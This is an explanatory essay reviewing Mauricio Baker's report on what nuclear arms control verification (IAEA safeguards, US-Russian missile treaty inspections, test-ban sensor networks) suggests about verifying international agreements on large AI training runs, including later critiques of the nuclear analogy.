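# Mauricio Baker on Nuclear Arms Control Verification and AI Treaties

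## Baker's question and how nuclear agreements are checked

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) is a report by Mauricio Baker of Stanford University on whether governments could check each other's compliance with an agreement about artificial intelligence. Baker draws on nuclear arms control, where states have checked on one another for more than fifty years under over a dozen agreements. Baker counts only two other major arms agreements since the Second World War that require verification, one on chemical weapons and one on conventional forces in Europe.

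The report came out in April 2023. Baker did most of the work as an independent contractor for OpenAI's policy research team, and says the views are not necessarily OpenAI's. The connection is relevant because OpenAI trains the kind of model that such an agreement would cover, though the report's nuclear history comes from public sources such as treaty texts, a textbook and IAEA publications.

Baker covers only the training of AI models on very large numbers of specialised chips. An AI model contains a huge quantity of adjustable numbers, and training means feeding it data and correcting those numbers until its output improves. A training run is one complete computation of this kind. An AI chip is a processor specialised for this arithmetic, and developers install thousands of them in a data centre, a building that supplies power, cooling and network connections. Baker's reference case is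 PaLM, a language model from 2022 that Google trained on about 6,000 chips for two months. This took about 1,000 chip-years, where a chip-year is the work one chip does in a year.

Baker concentrates on chips because the other two drivers of AI progress, algorithms and data, are harder to track. The argument therefore doesn't cover dangerous AI work that needs few chips. It also doesn't address whether a treaty would be a good idea, or whether negotiations would break down for reasons unrelated to verification. Baker has in mind rules such as a duty to stop a training run once the model's skill at cyberattacks passes a set level, or to get an independent auditor's approval before starting a risky run.

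### Why checking can make or break an agreement

Baker argues that cheating becomes more likely when it is hard to detect. A government that expects to get away with it has less reason to hold back. It also has more reason to cheat preemptively, because it suspects that others already are. And if one government does cheat, the others are less likely to find out in time to stop it.

This reasoning needs two assumptions, which Baker puts in a footnote. One is that governments will recognise a weak system as weak, which seems fair given how much expert attention these systems get. The other is that either each side gains by cheating whatever the other does (a prisoner's dilemma, in game theory), or each would prefer to comply if it trusted the other to do so (an assurance game with low trust). Where neither side has such incentives, an agreement can survive with hardly any checking. The 2002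 Moscow Treaty between the United States and Russia had no verification measures of its own. US intelligence agencies concluded that they could not confidently verify Russian compliance once an older treaty's inspections lapsed, but they expected Russia to comply anyway because a bigger arsenal cost too much to maintain. Wan, Miars and colleagues (2026) write in *Trust but Quantify* that an agreement is only as strong as the ability to verify it, which is a good rule for agreements that somebody badly wants to break. Baker expects that states might come to badly want to break agreements on AI.

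Demanding too much checking can also prevent an agreement, since the inspector may learn things the host wants to hide. In *Negotiating Nuclear Verification*, which draws on the experience of former negotiators, Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues (2026) note that inspectors need detailed, current data on where a country keeps its missiles, but an enemy needs the same data to target them. The United States and the Soviet Union discussed a ban on all nuclear tests but could not agree on how many on-site inspections to allow, so in 1963 they settled for a ban that left underground testing legal. A few years later, the Soviets refused inspections in the first missile talks because they feared espionage. An AI company or a defence ministry would presumably have a similar worry about letting a foreign inspector near the computers that hold its models.

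### The claim

Baker concludes that, with certain preparations, the foreseeable difficulties of verifying rules on large training runs would mostly be "manageable", and calls this view "qualified optimism". A difficulty counts as manageable only if some nuclear verification system faced a similar or greater one, and states still adopted that system and it worked.

For example, verifying an AI treaty would probably require states to reveal where their data centres are, which they might dislike. But the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were, and almost every country has told international inspectors where its nuclear power plants are, so this difficulty is manageable by Baker's test. The test considers each difficulty separately, and the precedent for each may come from a different nuclear system. Passing the test several times is therefore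 weaker evidence than a single system that faced all the difficulties at once would be.

Two preparations matter most. The first is technical and involves developing ways to check AI hardware that protect the owner's secrets, create no new security holes and have an acceptable cost. Baker imagines chips with a built-in feature that helps show what they have been doing, such as an activity log that nobody can alter without leaving traces. For the engineering, Baker relies on a proposal that another researcher, Yonadav Shavit, published around the same time. The second is institutional. States would set up an early, incomplete verification system, with legal powers flexible enough that they could close its gaps quickly once they had the political will. Baker calls these "tall orders", and returned to the technical one with four co-authors in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025).

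### Three families of agreement

The largest family of nuclear agreements tries to stop nuclear weapons from spreading. Its central agreement is the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, in which states without nuclear weapons promise never to make them. But a civilian power programme uses much of the same equipment as a weapons programme. Centrifuges that enrich uranium for reactor fuel can, after some rearranging, enrich it for bombs, and reactors produce plutonium as a by-product.

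Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, check compliance by tracking uranium and plutonium. Obtaining weapon-usable material is the hardest step in making a bomb, and the material is unusually easy to trace because it is rare and radioactive. The agency carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year across more than 1,300 facilities, according to the Alva Myrdal Centre (2026), a research centre at Uppsala University. Baker puts the 2022 verification budget at roughly $150 million.

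These checks, which the IAEA calls safeguards, rest on two kinds of legal agreement. The Comprehensive Safeguards Agreement is standard for states without nuclear weapons and is meant for checking the facilities that a state has declared to the agency. The Additional Protocol, which the agency's board approved in 1997 after the discovery of a secret weapons programme in Iraq, gives inspectors wider information and access to look for undeclared sites as well. More than half of the states concerned have accepted such a protocol.

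In the second family of agreements, the United States and the Soviet Union, later Russia, limited their own arsenals and checked each other without an international agency. The first agreements, in 1972, relied only on satellites and other remote tools. On-site inspections began with the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, which abolished a whole class of missiles. Glaser (2024), in *Nuclear Arms Control & Verification*, counts about 850 inspections under the INF Treaty and more than 1,100 under START I, the 1991 treaty on long-range weapons. The last of these treaties, New START, was signed in 2010 and capped each side at 1,550 deployed strategic warheads. About a decade later, the Federation of American Scientists' *A Decade After Signing, New START Treaty Is Working* counted 328 inspections and 19,852 notifications to date.

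No treaty in that family is still in operation. New START inspections paused for the COVID-19 pandemic, and Russia has refused to host them since 2022 (U.S. State Department, 2025). The treaty expired in February 2026, leaving the United States and Russia without a shared limit on strategic arms for the first time in decades, as Lewis and Stein (2026) point out in *(Just Like) New START is Over*. In November 2026 the American, Russian and Chinese presidents agreed to hold talks on nuclear risks, but their statement set out no steps towards limits, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026).

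Test bans form the third family, and most of the checking happens from far away. A nuclear explosion sends waves through rock, water and air, and can release distinctive radioactive particles. The parties to the 1963 ban watched for these with their own equipment. For the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996, an international organisation has spent over two decades building a network of about 300 sensor stations. Its analysts locate an explosion much as seismologists locate an earthquake, or trace particles caught at a station back to their source by running a model of the world's winds backwards. Several of the 44 states that must ratify the treaty have not done so, so it has never entered into force. The network operates anyway, but the treaty's on-site inspections cannot begin until it takes effect.

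### The methods, from declarations to challenge inspections

Outside the test bans, verification usually starts with states declaring what they have and where it is. Everything else tests that declaration. New START required full data exchanges twice a year, plus 43 types of notification for events such as the movement of a missile, according to the U.S. State Department. Inspections then confirmed the data, and satellites backed up both.

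Baker gives two reasons why requiring a country to submit a written statement helps, even if the statement is false. First, detail makes a lie easier to catch. If Russia reported only its total number of long-range missiles, another country would have to know about many bases to prove the figure wrong. If Russia has to report a number for each base, a visit to a single base can expose the lie.

Second, a state that lies may contradict itself. Syria's atomic energy agency bought large quantities of the mineral barite between 2002 and 2006, and Syria later told the IAEA that it was for shielding radiotherapy rooms in hospitals. But the shipping documents gave the purpose as acid filtration, and the Syrian agency had stopped the deliveries after the destruction of a building that the IAEA came to regard as very likely a secret reactor. Syria was answering inspectors' questions rather than filing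 a routine declaration, but inspectors can check a declaration for contradictions in the same way. Also, once a state has to list all its nuclear sites, finding an unlisted one is itself strong evidence that the site's purpose is not peaceful, since there is rarely a peaceful reason to hide one.

Much of the work at declared sites is simple. Inspectors count things, measure a missile with a tape measure, or tip a can of nuclear material to feel its weight. In one type of New START inspection, the visiting team picked a missile at short notice and counted its warheads. According to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*, the host could cover the warheads to hide their design, as long as inspectors could still count them.

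The IAEA has a harder version of this problem, because material can disappear in large amounts from a few containers or in tiny amounts from many. Its inspectors take quick, rough measurements of many containers to detect large removals, and precise measurements of a random sample to detect small ones. Suppose a state has skimmed material from one container in ten. The chance that 22 randomly chosen containers are all untouched is 0.9 to the power of 22, or just under 10 per cent, so a precise check of those 22 catches the theft about nine times in ten. The result is nearly the same whether the store holds 1,000 containers or 100,000. The IAEA aims for a detection probability of 90 to 95 per cent for the most sensitive material.

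Seals and cameras save inspectors from recounting everything. If a container's tamper-evident seal is intact, or the camera over a storage pool shows that nobody has touched the contents, the previous count still holds. Serial numbers and other unique identifiers guard against the host replacing a regulated item with a lookalike. New START extended these identifiers to every missile and bomber it covered.

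States also give the IAEA the floor plans of their nuclear facilities. Inspectors compare the plans with the actual buildings during construction and afterwards, sometimes using equipment that can detect alterations or hidden underground rooms nearby. This makes it harder to build a secret exit or workshop, and it helps the agency decide where to put its instruments.

The United States and the Soviet Union also stationed monitors at a few of each other's missile factories. About 30 monitors lived beside each plant and watched its fence and exits around the clock, without going inside. At Votkinsk in Russia, American monitors X-rayed outgoing loads to confirm that the factory was making only a permitted type of missile, while Soviet monitors kept watch at Magna in Utah. New START dropped the practice, reportedly because it was expensive and not very useful.

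All of this applies only to sites a state has declared. To look beyond those sites, states use national technical means, the treaty term for their own remote tools, such as satellites and radar. Several treaties ban interference with these tools, such as jamming a satellite or throwing a net over a mobile missile. Glaser recounts that START I also required the host, at the other side's request, to open the roofs of its missile shelters and display the launchers so that satellites could see them.

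Satellite pictures are often ambiguous, and a file from a foreign intelligence service may be forged. Challenge inspections are meant to settle such doubts by letting inspectors visit suspected sites that have not been declared. Under the Additional Protocol, IAEA inspectors can wipe surfaces at such a site with a cloth and have a laboratory check it for particles of nuclear material. Samples from three suspected sites in Iran contained man-made uranium particles that Iran struggled to explain.

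The agency still has to know where to go, and it depends mainly on tips from national intelligence services, which no treaty requires them to give. A state may also say that it cannot open a particular location, but it must then make every reasonable effort to satisfy the inspectors without delay by other means, for instance at a neighbouring site.

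## The compliance record: what nuclear verification caught and missed

Baker judges the nuclear systems by how often they missed a violation. In each of the three families, the strongest widely adopted system has no known major failure, while earlier and weaker systems did worse. For non-proliferation, the strongest system is a Comprehensive Safeguards Agreement together with an Additional Protocol. For the American and Russian arsenals, it is the inspection regime of the INF Treaty, START I and New START, and for test bans, it is the international sensor network. Baker found at most a few known attempts at serious cheating under these systems, and all of them were discovered.

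### The gap before 1991

Comprehensive Safeguards Agreements have done well at the sites that states declare. As far as Baker could find, no state in about fifty years tried to divert a "significant quantity" of nuclear material from a facility under such an agreement. The IAEA sets this quantity at 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, which is roughly what one bomb needs. Critics think half or even an eighth of that could be enough.

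Baker cites a count of seven states that pursued nuclear weapons while belonging to the Non-Proliferation Treaty as states without them: Iran, Iraq, Libya, North Korea, South Korea, Syria and Yugoslavia. None obtained a weapon while still a member, and North Korea announced its withdrawal several years before it had one. After invading Kuwait, Iraq's government planned to take uranium from an inspected reactor, but it dropped the plan when bombing by a US-led coalition accidentally destroyed other equipment it needed.

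The more common route was to build in secret. Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria all set up undeclared facilities while under Comprehensive Safeguards Agreements, and the IAEA's checks did not reveal them. The agency also missed weapons research in Yugoslavia and South Korea's weapons-related purchases abroad. Iraq came closest to a bomb, and did some of the secret work in buildings next to ones that inspectors were visiting. Other governments learned how far Iraq had got only after its defeat in 1991.

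Mayhew and colleagues recount that the standard text of these agreements came from a committee the IAEA's board set up after the Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970. Experts have offered four reasons why the negotiators left out a serious search for secret sites: the negotiators expected national intelligence services to find and report such sites, thought few states could master the whole chain of nuclear production alone, believed governments would never let inspectors roam, and knew of no good method for finding a hidden plant. Baker warns that the experts give little evidence for these explanations, though a 1983 IAEA publication did call it "probable" that intelligence services would detect any significant undeclared facility, a view that proved too hopeful in Iraq.

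The gap came partly from how the IAEA used its authority. The Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program* (2026) notes that comprehensive agreements do empower the agency to detect undeclared activities. It could always ask for a "special inspection" of a suspect place, but governments tended to accept one only when credible evidence of a violation already existed. It didn't hold one in Syria even after Israel bombed a building that news outlets suspected of housing a reactor. After 1991 the agency concluded that its existing agreements allowed it to take environmental samples and to demand building designs earlier, and it started doing both. Baker's statement that these agreements were not designed to detect secret facilities therefore fits how the agency used them better than it fits their legal scope.

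Even the weaker system sometimes caught more than people expected. After North Korea accepted a comprehensive agreement, the first inspections showed that it had processed more plutonium than it had admitted.

### What Additional Protocols changed

The IAEA needed a new agreement, the Additional Protocol, to gain powers beyond those in existing agreements, and each state had to accept it separately. A state that has done so must also tell the IAEA about uranium mines and mills, factories that make centrifuges, nuclear research that uses no nuclear material, and the other buildings on a nuclear site. Inspectors can visit any of these at 24 hours' notice. The rule about other buildings closes the loophole Iraq had used.

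Baker describes the protocols as nearly untested against secret weapons work. No state is known to have built or run a secret plant for making nuclear material while under one. Iran, which denies wanting a bomb, is the only state known to have pursued a weapons programme under a protocol. Inspectors used their wider access to visit three undeclared Iranian locations in 2019 and 2020 (IAEA, 2025), and found the uranium particles that Iran struggled to explain. Baker counts this as a successful detection.

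Later findings suggest that detection was slow. In May 2025 the IAEA concluded that Iran had run an undeclared nuclear programme until the early 2000s, according to Reuters' *IAEA report says Iran had secret activities with undeclared nuclear material* (2025). Two of the three locations, Varamin and Marivan, were part of that programme, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Analysis of the IAEA's Comprehensive Iran NPT Safeguards Report* (2025). Iran applied its Additional Protocol only from December 2003 to February 2006 and from January 2016 to February 2021, according to the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025). Most of the hidden work therefore took place before the protocol applied, and inspectors found traces of it more than a decade later.

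The third location, Turquzabad, is a less favourable case for the protocol. The Institute for Science and International Security reports that Iran used the site from 2009 to 2018 to store nuclear material or equipment left over from the programme. The protocol was in use for roughly the last two years of that period, but inspectors did not take samples there until 2019. The case is good evidence that sampling can expose old activity, but it does little to show that the system would expose a current programme in time for anyone to stop it.

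The IAEA is also slow where nobody suspects anything serious. Of the 132 states that had both agreements in force in 2021, the agency was still evaluating 60 for undeclared material and activities. The pandemic doesn't explain this, because the figure for 2019 was 62 of 131. An open evaluation means that the agency can't yet say that the state has nothing hidden, but it isn't an accusation.

### Who finds the secret sites

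The IAEA has investigated undeclared facilities in four states, and its routine procedures did not lead it to any of the sites. Baker finds that in Syria, North Korea and Iran, the agency acted mainly or entirely on tips from national intelligence services. In Iraq, it used special powers that the UN Security Council gave it after the war.

The details reflect poorly on the inspectors, who learned of these facilities from others. Western intelligence services told the IAEA about Syria's reactor after Israel had destroyed it. Many people credit an Iranian dissident group with exposing Iran's first two secret facilities, though Baker finds it more convincing that American intelligence had tipped off the agency first. Iran disclosed a third facility itself, reportedly because it had discovered that Western services already knew about it.

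Almost all of these cases come from states without an Additional Protocol in force, so they can't show how often the IAEA would need tips under that stronger system. But the agency relies on tips because intelligence services can recruit spies, intercept messages and watch the trade in suspicious equipment, which it mostly can't do, and the Protocol doesn't change that. Inspectors can then check a tip and publish a finding that other governments will believe, which a spy agency with secret methods and national loyalties would struggle to do. Inspectors and intelligence services therefore share the credit for the good record. An AI inspectorate modelled on the IAEA would need similar help, which governments could choose not to give.

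### One missile and six explosions

Across the INF Treaty, START I and New START, Baker found only one allegation of a serious secret violation. The United States accused Russia of developing and flight-testing a ground-launched missile that the INF Treaty banned. The accusation came 26 years after the treaty took effect and about five years after Russia began developing the missile.

Baker tentatively concludes that American monitoring was adequate. Testing continued for roughly two years after the accusation, and the missile may have been impossible to recognise as a violation until the later tests. Five years after the accusation, American officials reportedly put the number deployed at under 100, less than a fifteenth of the Soviet intermediate-range force before the treaty. The evidence for this timeline comes mostly from the US government, which was a party to the dispute. Satellites,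 radar and presumably spies did most of the detecting, since inspectors under these treaties visited only declared sites.

Five years was perhaps quick enough for a missile that took longer than that to become a significant force, but it would be far too slow for a training run like PaLM's, which took two months.

Neither the United States nor Russia is widely thought to have tried the most serious violation, keeping far more long-range weapons than the limits allowed. Russia's complaints were mostly minor or strained, such as its argument that American drones counted as banned cruise missiles. Under the older treaties, which relied only on remote monitoring, the two sides accused each other of building banned radars, but it is hard to judge the monitoring from those disputes.

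Baker found no clear violation of test bans as of 2023. The main doubtful case is the 1979 Vela incident, when a member of the 1963 treaty may have tested a weapon, but today's sensor network did not exist then. The network has since detected all six of North Korea's known tests. North Korea had not signed the 1996 treaty and announced the tests itself, so the detections are good evidence that the equipment works but weak evidence that it would catch a violator, who would presumably make a secret test as small and quiet as possible.

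### How much a clean record can prove

A few successes establish little about a system's detection rate, as a rough calculation (not Baker's) shows. Suppose a system catches each attempt independently with the same probability *p*. The chance that it catches all of *k* attempts is then *p*^*k*. The 95 per cent lower bound on the detection rate is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5 per cent, which is 0.05^(1/*k*).

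With one attempt and one catch, the lower bound on the detection rate is 5 per cent, because even a system that missed nineteen cheats out of twenty would have a one-in-twenty chance of catching the first. Additional Protocols and the three inspected missile treaties each have about one known serious attempt, so their records support a bound of roughly 5 per cent. Six catches out of six raise the bound to about 61 per cent. It would take 29 catches in a row to support a detection rate of 90 per cent, the lower end of the IAEA's target for the most sensitive declared material.

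These figures still overstate verification's success. North Korea's six tests all came from one country that wasn't hiding them, so they hardly count as six independent attempts to cheat. People also usually know about an attempt only if somebody caught it, so the record would look just as good no matter how many violations stayed perfectly hidden.

Baker accepts that the public wouldn't know about a well-kept secret, but gives two reasons to think there are few. Governments want nuclear weapons partly for deterrence and prestige, and both work better if other countries know about the weapons. Secrets also tend to come out when leaders or their interests change, as happened to some degree in Yugoslavia, Brazil, South Africa, Iraq and Libya. Syria now looks like another case. In *Syria*, a British statement to the IAEA's board, Farrey (2026) credits the country with significant steps to deal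 with the Assad regime's legacy and help settle nuclear questions that had been open for fifteen years.

These replies work best for large programmes that succeeded, but even some of those were kept quiet. Israel and South Africa, two of the ten states that most experts believe have acquired nuclear weapons, did not promptly announce it. A government whose programme failed or stopped early has little to boast about. The point about deterrence may also apply poorly to AI, since a government with a model that is good at cyberattacks might prefer to keep it secret.

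Baker treats the lack of attempts to cheat as some evidence that governments believed the systems would catch them. But a government planning a secret programme can decline an Additional Protocol, and then its cheating never counts against the stronger system. The evidence of deterrence is better at declared sites, where nearly every state has to accept inspections. Four governments that wanted weapons went to the trouble and expense of building secret facilities, which suggests that they thought stealing material from inspected sites was too risky.

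### Open refusal and weak enforcement

Since 2023, the main problem has instead been that Iran has openly kept inspectors out, and the IAEA knows it cannot see what is there.

Iran stopped applying its Additional Protocol in February 2021, and the IAEA has had no access to undeclared locations since. On 12 June 2025 the agency's board found Iran in non-compliance for failing to cooperate over undeclared material and activities. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear facilities the next day, the United States joined later that month, and the IAEA withdrew all its inspectors. An agreement to restore inspections lasted from September to November 2025, when Iran cancelled it. American and Israeli forces attacked Iran again in February 2026.

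The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) reports that Iran had declared 22 nuclear facilities by June 2026, but inspectors had entered only those at the Bushehr power station during the reporting period. War damage explains only part of this lack of access, because ten facilities outside Bushehr were unaffected by the attacks of June 2025. Iran told the agency that the attacks and continuing threats made normal inspections "legally untenable and materially impracticable".

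The agency has also lost track of Iran's enriched uranium. Just before the bombing, it estimated that Iran had 440.9 kg enriched up to 60 per cent, all but 8 kg of which it had verified. That stock could contain about 265 kg of uranium-235, more than ten times the IAEA's significant quantity. Satellite images have since shown regular traffic at the tunnels in Isfahan where Iran stored some of the material. The IAEA asked to inspect them, and Iran refused.

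Iran also declared an enrichment plant at Isfahan on 12 June 2025. Inspectors planned to visit it on 13 June, but the bombing started that day. As of November 2026, the agency still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it held nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Murphy (2026), in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*, reports that Bushehr was again the only place inspected in the latest quarter. Four Western governments argued at the IAEA that no technical reason remained for keeping inspectors away.

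New START is another case of open refusal. The United States had regularly certified Russian compliance in earlier years, and Baker reasonably says that Russia's later suspension of the treaty was not a subtle evasion of the monitoring. But inspections stopped during the pandemic and never resumed, so the inspection record ends about six years before the treaty expired in February 2026.

An open refusal at least warns the other side. Under its rules, the IAEA can report a state to the Security Council merely because it cannot verify the state's compliance, without proof that the state has diverted anything. But the Non-Proliferation Treaty sets no penalties, so other governments have to decide how to respond. Inspectors found North Korea's false plutonium figures, but after years of diplomacy the country still built the bomb. The INF Treaty collapsed in 2019 after the two sides failed to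 settle their accusations in its joint commission. Mayhew and colleagues conclude that governments should raise such disputes early and privately, before public accusations harden their positions.

Baker's claim that nuclear verification has had no known major failure is about detection, and neither North Korea nor the INF dispute contradicts it. An AI agreement could match that detection record and still fail if a government shut inspectors out of its data centres and finished a training run before others agreed on a response.

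## The negotiating record, and where chips differ from nuclear material

Inspectors can detect cheating only where governments have agreed to let them in, so Baker's second kind of evidence is the record of what governments objected to when they negotiated nuclear inspections. This record is limited, consisting mostly of histories of the IAEA talks and accounts by Rose Gottemoeller, the chief US negotiator of New START. Baker found no detailed public source on the informal bargaining.

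Baker counts eleven pressures on the negotiators. Some are predictable, such as cost and national sovereignty, and others are odd. New START required the two sides to exchange missile flight-test data because some senators remembered such data as central to the success of START I, although Gottemoeller says the two sides no longer needed it. Countries objected most to checks on the industries they led in, so major uranium producers opposed inspections of mines. START I let either side suspend nearly the whole inspection system while it dispersed its nuclear forces in a crisis.

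Baker sets aside six of the eleven because they look less serious for AI or because the proposed preparations already deal with them. The other five form three obstacles: concerns about secrecy and security, direct cost, and the lack of legal powers and precedents.

One of the six probably deserved more attention. States without nuclear weapons worried that inspections would put their nuclear industries at a disadvantage, and this worry reportedly eased only after the nuclear-armed states volunteered their own commercial plants for inspection. For AI, Baker suggests that treaty members could protect their industries with shared export controls and technical cooperation. Those measures might protect against competitors outside the treaty, but they would do little for an American company worried about a Chinese competitor if both countries were members.

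### What the precedents show

An AI inspectorate would need to know where the data centres are. The United States and the Soviet Union set a strong precedent for sharing this information when they exchanged the locations of their missile bases.

Inspecting the chips is harder, and Baker cites New START, under which inspectors counted warheads through a soft cover. States also accepted inspectors and cameras near sensitive centrifuge designs, but they escorted the inspectors, checked their equipment and did not allow live camera feeds to leave the country. In 1998 the IAEA reported that it knew of no substantiated leak of its inspection data since 1970.

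These cases show that governments will let foreign inspectors get close to secrets. They are weaker evidence that inspectors could verify an AI treaty without learning those secrets. Inspectors can count warheads under a cloth, but they can't tell what a chip has computed by looking at it. Baker accepts this and therefore calls for new inspection methods that protect the owner's secrets.

For direct cost, Baker relies on rough arithmetic rather than a single precedent. For the third obstacle, the missing legal powers, the precedent is the gradual expansion of inspections. The IAEA's first inspection system covered only research and experimental reactors. During the 1960s it grew to cover all the nuclear facilities a state declared, and after the discovery of Iraq's secret programme the IAEA also began to look for undeclared ones. Early on, according to an IAEA history, governments would have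 regarded short-notice inspections as "inadmissible infractions of national sovereignty". American and Soviet inspectors likewise started with intermediate-range missiles and later moved on to long-range ones.

The IAEA could adopt some changes, such as new instruments for inspectors, by majority vote, and these came quickly. Changes that national legislatures had to ratify took years longer and still don't apply everywhere. Baker concludes that an AI agreement should give its inspectorate flexible powers from the start, but notes that nuclear negotiators feared governments would use such flexibility to weaken the system.

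Verification grew slowly, however, with more than thirty years between the first reactor inspections and the Additional Protocol. It can also shrink. The Moscow Treaty brought no inspections, and New START has expired without a successor, as Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) records. Starting with a weak system may be necessary, but it doesn't make a strong one likely.

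### How far chips resemble uranium

Baker compares the nuclear and AI cases in an appendix. Both involve equipment that has peaceful and dangerous uses and that holds secrets even when its owner is obeying the rules. Both require checks on companies as well as governments. Inspectors can count items in both cases, though chips are arguably easier to count than nuclear material. A large nuclear plant may hold a hundred tonnes of material as powder, pellets, rods and scrap, while a chip is a separate object that can carry its own identification number.

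Companies play only loosely similar roles in nuclear technology and AI. Private power companies run many of the reactors that the IAEA inspects, but governments developed nuclear weapons and kept control of them. Private companies do most of the leading AI research. Participants at a Washington meeting in February 2026 repeatedly stressed this difference, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026).

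Baker lists four main differences between chips and nuclear material. One is that chips leave nothing like the radioactive particles that nuclear work scatters. Inspectors found evidence of nuclear work at Iran's hidden sites by testing swabs in a laboratory, years after the work had ended. A running data centre is easy to notice because it needs so much power and cooling, but once the owner has moved the chips out, inspectors have no comparable residue to test. Verification of AI would therefore depend much more on records made while the work was under way.

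A second, more serious difference is that an AI inspectorate may have to establish what a chip computed, perhaps with only limited access to the software and the model. The same chips in the same building could train a permitted model one month and a forbidden one the next. Baker writes that nuclear arms control "offers no obvious analogues" for this. That is a large concession, because most of the rules Baker has in mind concern what a training run does, and counting chips can't verify compliance with them.

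The supply chain is the one difference in AI's favour. Uranium mines and nuclear plants are spread over many countries, while few companies can make advanced chips, so inspectors would have few factories to watch. This still broadly holds. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, calls the chip supply chain "concentrated and often brittle". But Baker's list of prominent manufacturers includes SMIC, a Chinese company, alongside TSMC of Taiwan, Samsung of South Korea and Intel of the United States, so inspectors would need China's permission to watch some of the factories.

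Finally, governments agree less about the dangers of AI than they did about those of nuclear weapons. Nuclear negotiators had seen what the weapons did, and a retired diplomat recalled that talks "began in earnest" only after the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962. Baker expects states to accept only less burdensome verification for AI as long as AI security stays a fairly low priority. Participants in the Federation of American Scientists meeting also contrasted well-understood nuclear dangers with AI dangers that are uncertain and keep changing. Baker and colleagues suggest that an AI-enabled terrorist attack or a near miss could change governments' minds. If so, governments might become willing to accept inspections when there is no time left to build the inspection system.

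Baker leaves open whether the number of inspections would be affordable and how much secret information inspectors would need. The value of the covered-warhead precedent depends on the second question.

### The falling computing threshold

Baker's list omits the difference that matters most for training runs, although a footnote touches on it. The IAEA's threshold of 8 kg of plutonium is based on physics. A bomb needs enough material to sustain an explosive chain reaction, and this amount doesn't shrink from year to year. Good design lowers it somewhat, which is why critics would cut the figure to a half or even an eighth, but a cleverer design can't make up for having no plutonium.

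AI has no known minimum of this kind. Researchers keep finding better algorithms, so training a model to a given level of skill takes less and less computing. Ho and colleagues (2025) estimate in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* that the computing required falls about sixfold a year. At that rate, it would fall by the critics' factor of eight in about fourteen months.

Suppose that a dangerous capability takes 1,000 chip-years today, about as much as PaLM took. After one year it would take 167 chip-years, and after two years 28. After three years it would take fewer than 5, or about 56 chips running for a month. The real decline would be less regular, since the compute needed falls faster for some skills than for others. Newer chips also do more computation each, so the number of chips needed could fall faster than this.

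In the footnote, Baker says that a treaty should ideally update its computing threshold so that it keeps covering high-risk work as algorithms improve. But a lower threshold requires more inspection. To have a 90 per cent chance of finding at least one chip involved in a violation, inspectors must examine about 2,300 chips at random if the violation involves one chip in every 1,000, and about 13,800 if it involves one in every 6,000. The lower threshold would also cover many smaller data centres that the original rule did not.

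Nuclear inspectors have a milder version of this problem. The IAEA times its visits to catch a theft of material before the state could finish a bomb. This usually means visiting every one, three or twelve months, depending on the material. Critics say modern centrifuges enrich uranium too quickly for that schedule.

The 2025 report's scope suits a falling threshold better than a permanent ban would. Baker and colleagues consider only work that uses thousands of AI chips for several months, so that states can set rules for the most advanced models without intruding on smaller projects. Governments could use this verification to oversee the frontier for a time, but not to hold back a fixed capability indefinitely. They would gain a period in which only inspected developers could build something new, and would have to use it to prepare for when everyone else could too. Baker and colleagues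 also warn that proving a model took fewer than a set number of operations doesn't prove that the limit addresses the danger.

Reasoning models offer another way around a threshold, besides cheaper training. As Daley points out, they can gain new abilities by computing for longer when they answer a question, without a new training run. The 2025 report partly closes this gap by also covering large-scale deployment, meaning the use of finished models.

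### Critics of the nuclear analogy

Baker's report is one of many works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear case. Hatz (2025) reviewed 43 scholarly examples in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* makes the broadest objection to all such work, which is that AI is a general-purpose technology, so different from nuclear technology that policy shouldn't start from the comparison. This objection is strong against proposals for an all-purpose "IAEA for AI" but weaker against Baker, who asks only whether states could check very large training runs.

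In the podcast episode *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy* (2026), LaRoche and Ankit Panda, a nuclear policy expert at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, argue that governing AI at home is harder and more urgent than building international frameworks, and should come first. The IAEA's methods support that order. States have to make their nuclear operators keep accounts of their material, which IAEA inspectors then check. An international chip inspectorate would likewise have little to check until national laws made companies count and report their chips.

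The second criticism comes from Panda and James McKeon's *Trust, but P(verify)* (2026), which distinguishes two jobs that AI researchers tend to confuse. The IAEA looks inside a country to confirm that its civilian nuclear programme really is civilian. Arms control verification lets states that have agreed on limits check whether the others are keeping to them, under whatever rules they have negotiated.

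Baker describes the histories of IAEA inspections and US-Russian treaty inspections separately, but accepts a precedent from either for the "manageable" test. This matters for the United States and China, the two countries an AI treaty would most need. Both are recognised nuclear-weapon states under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so neither has had to open its whole nuclear programme to the IAEA. China was also never a party to the INF Treaty, START I or New START. Baker can show that many countries accepted IAEA inspections and that Washington and Moscow accepted treaty inspections of each other, but China has accepted neither kind in full.

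Panda and McKeon also say that the main obstacles to strong nuclear verification were political, though the available technology also set limits. Baker would very likely agree, and lists in a footnote several obstacles outside the report's scope that could make negotiations fail, including international tensions, weak political will and the speed of technical change. The criticism therefore mostly limits what can be inferred from Baker's conclusion. Panda and McKeon urge technical preparation even while a political opening seems unlikely, and they call verification one area where the nuclear analogy is useful.

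Daley adds three warnings about how the obstacles affect one another. The test case is an agreement in which the United States and China must declare every training run above a set size and let the other side monitor it. The agreement is meant to give warning of new models, not to cap them.

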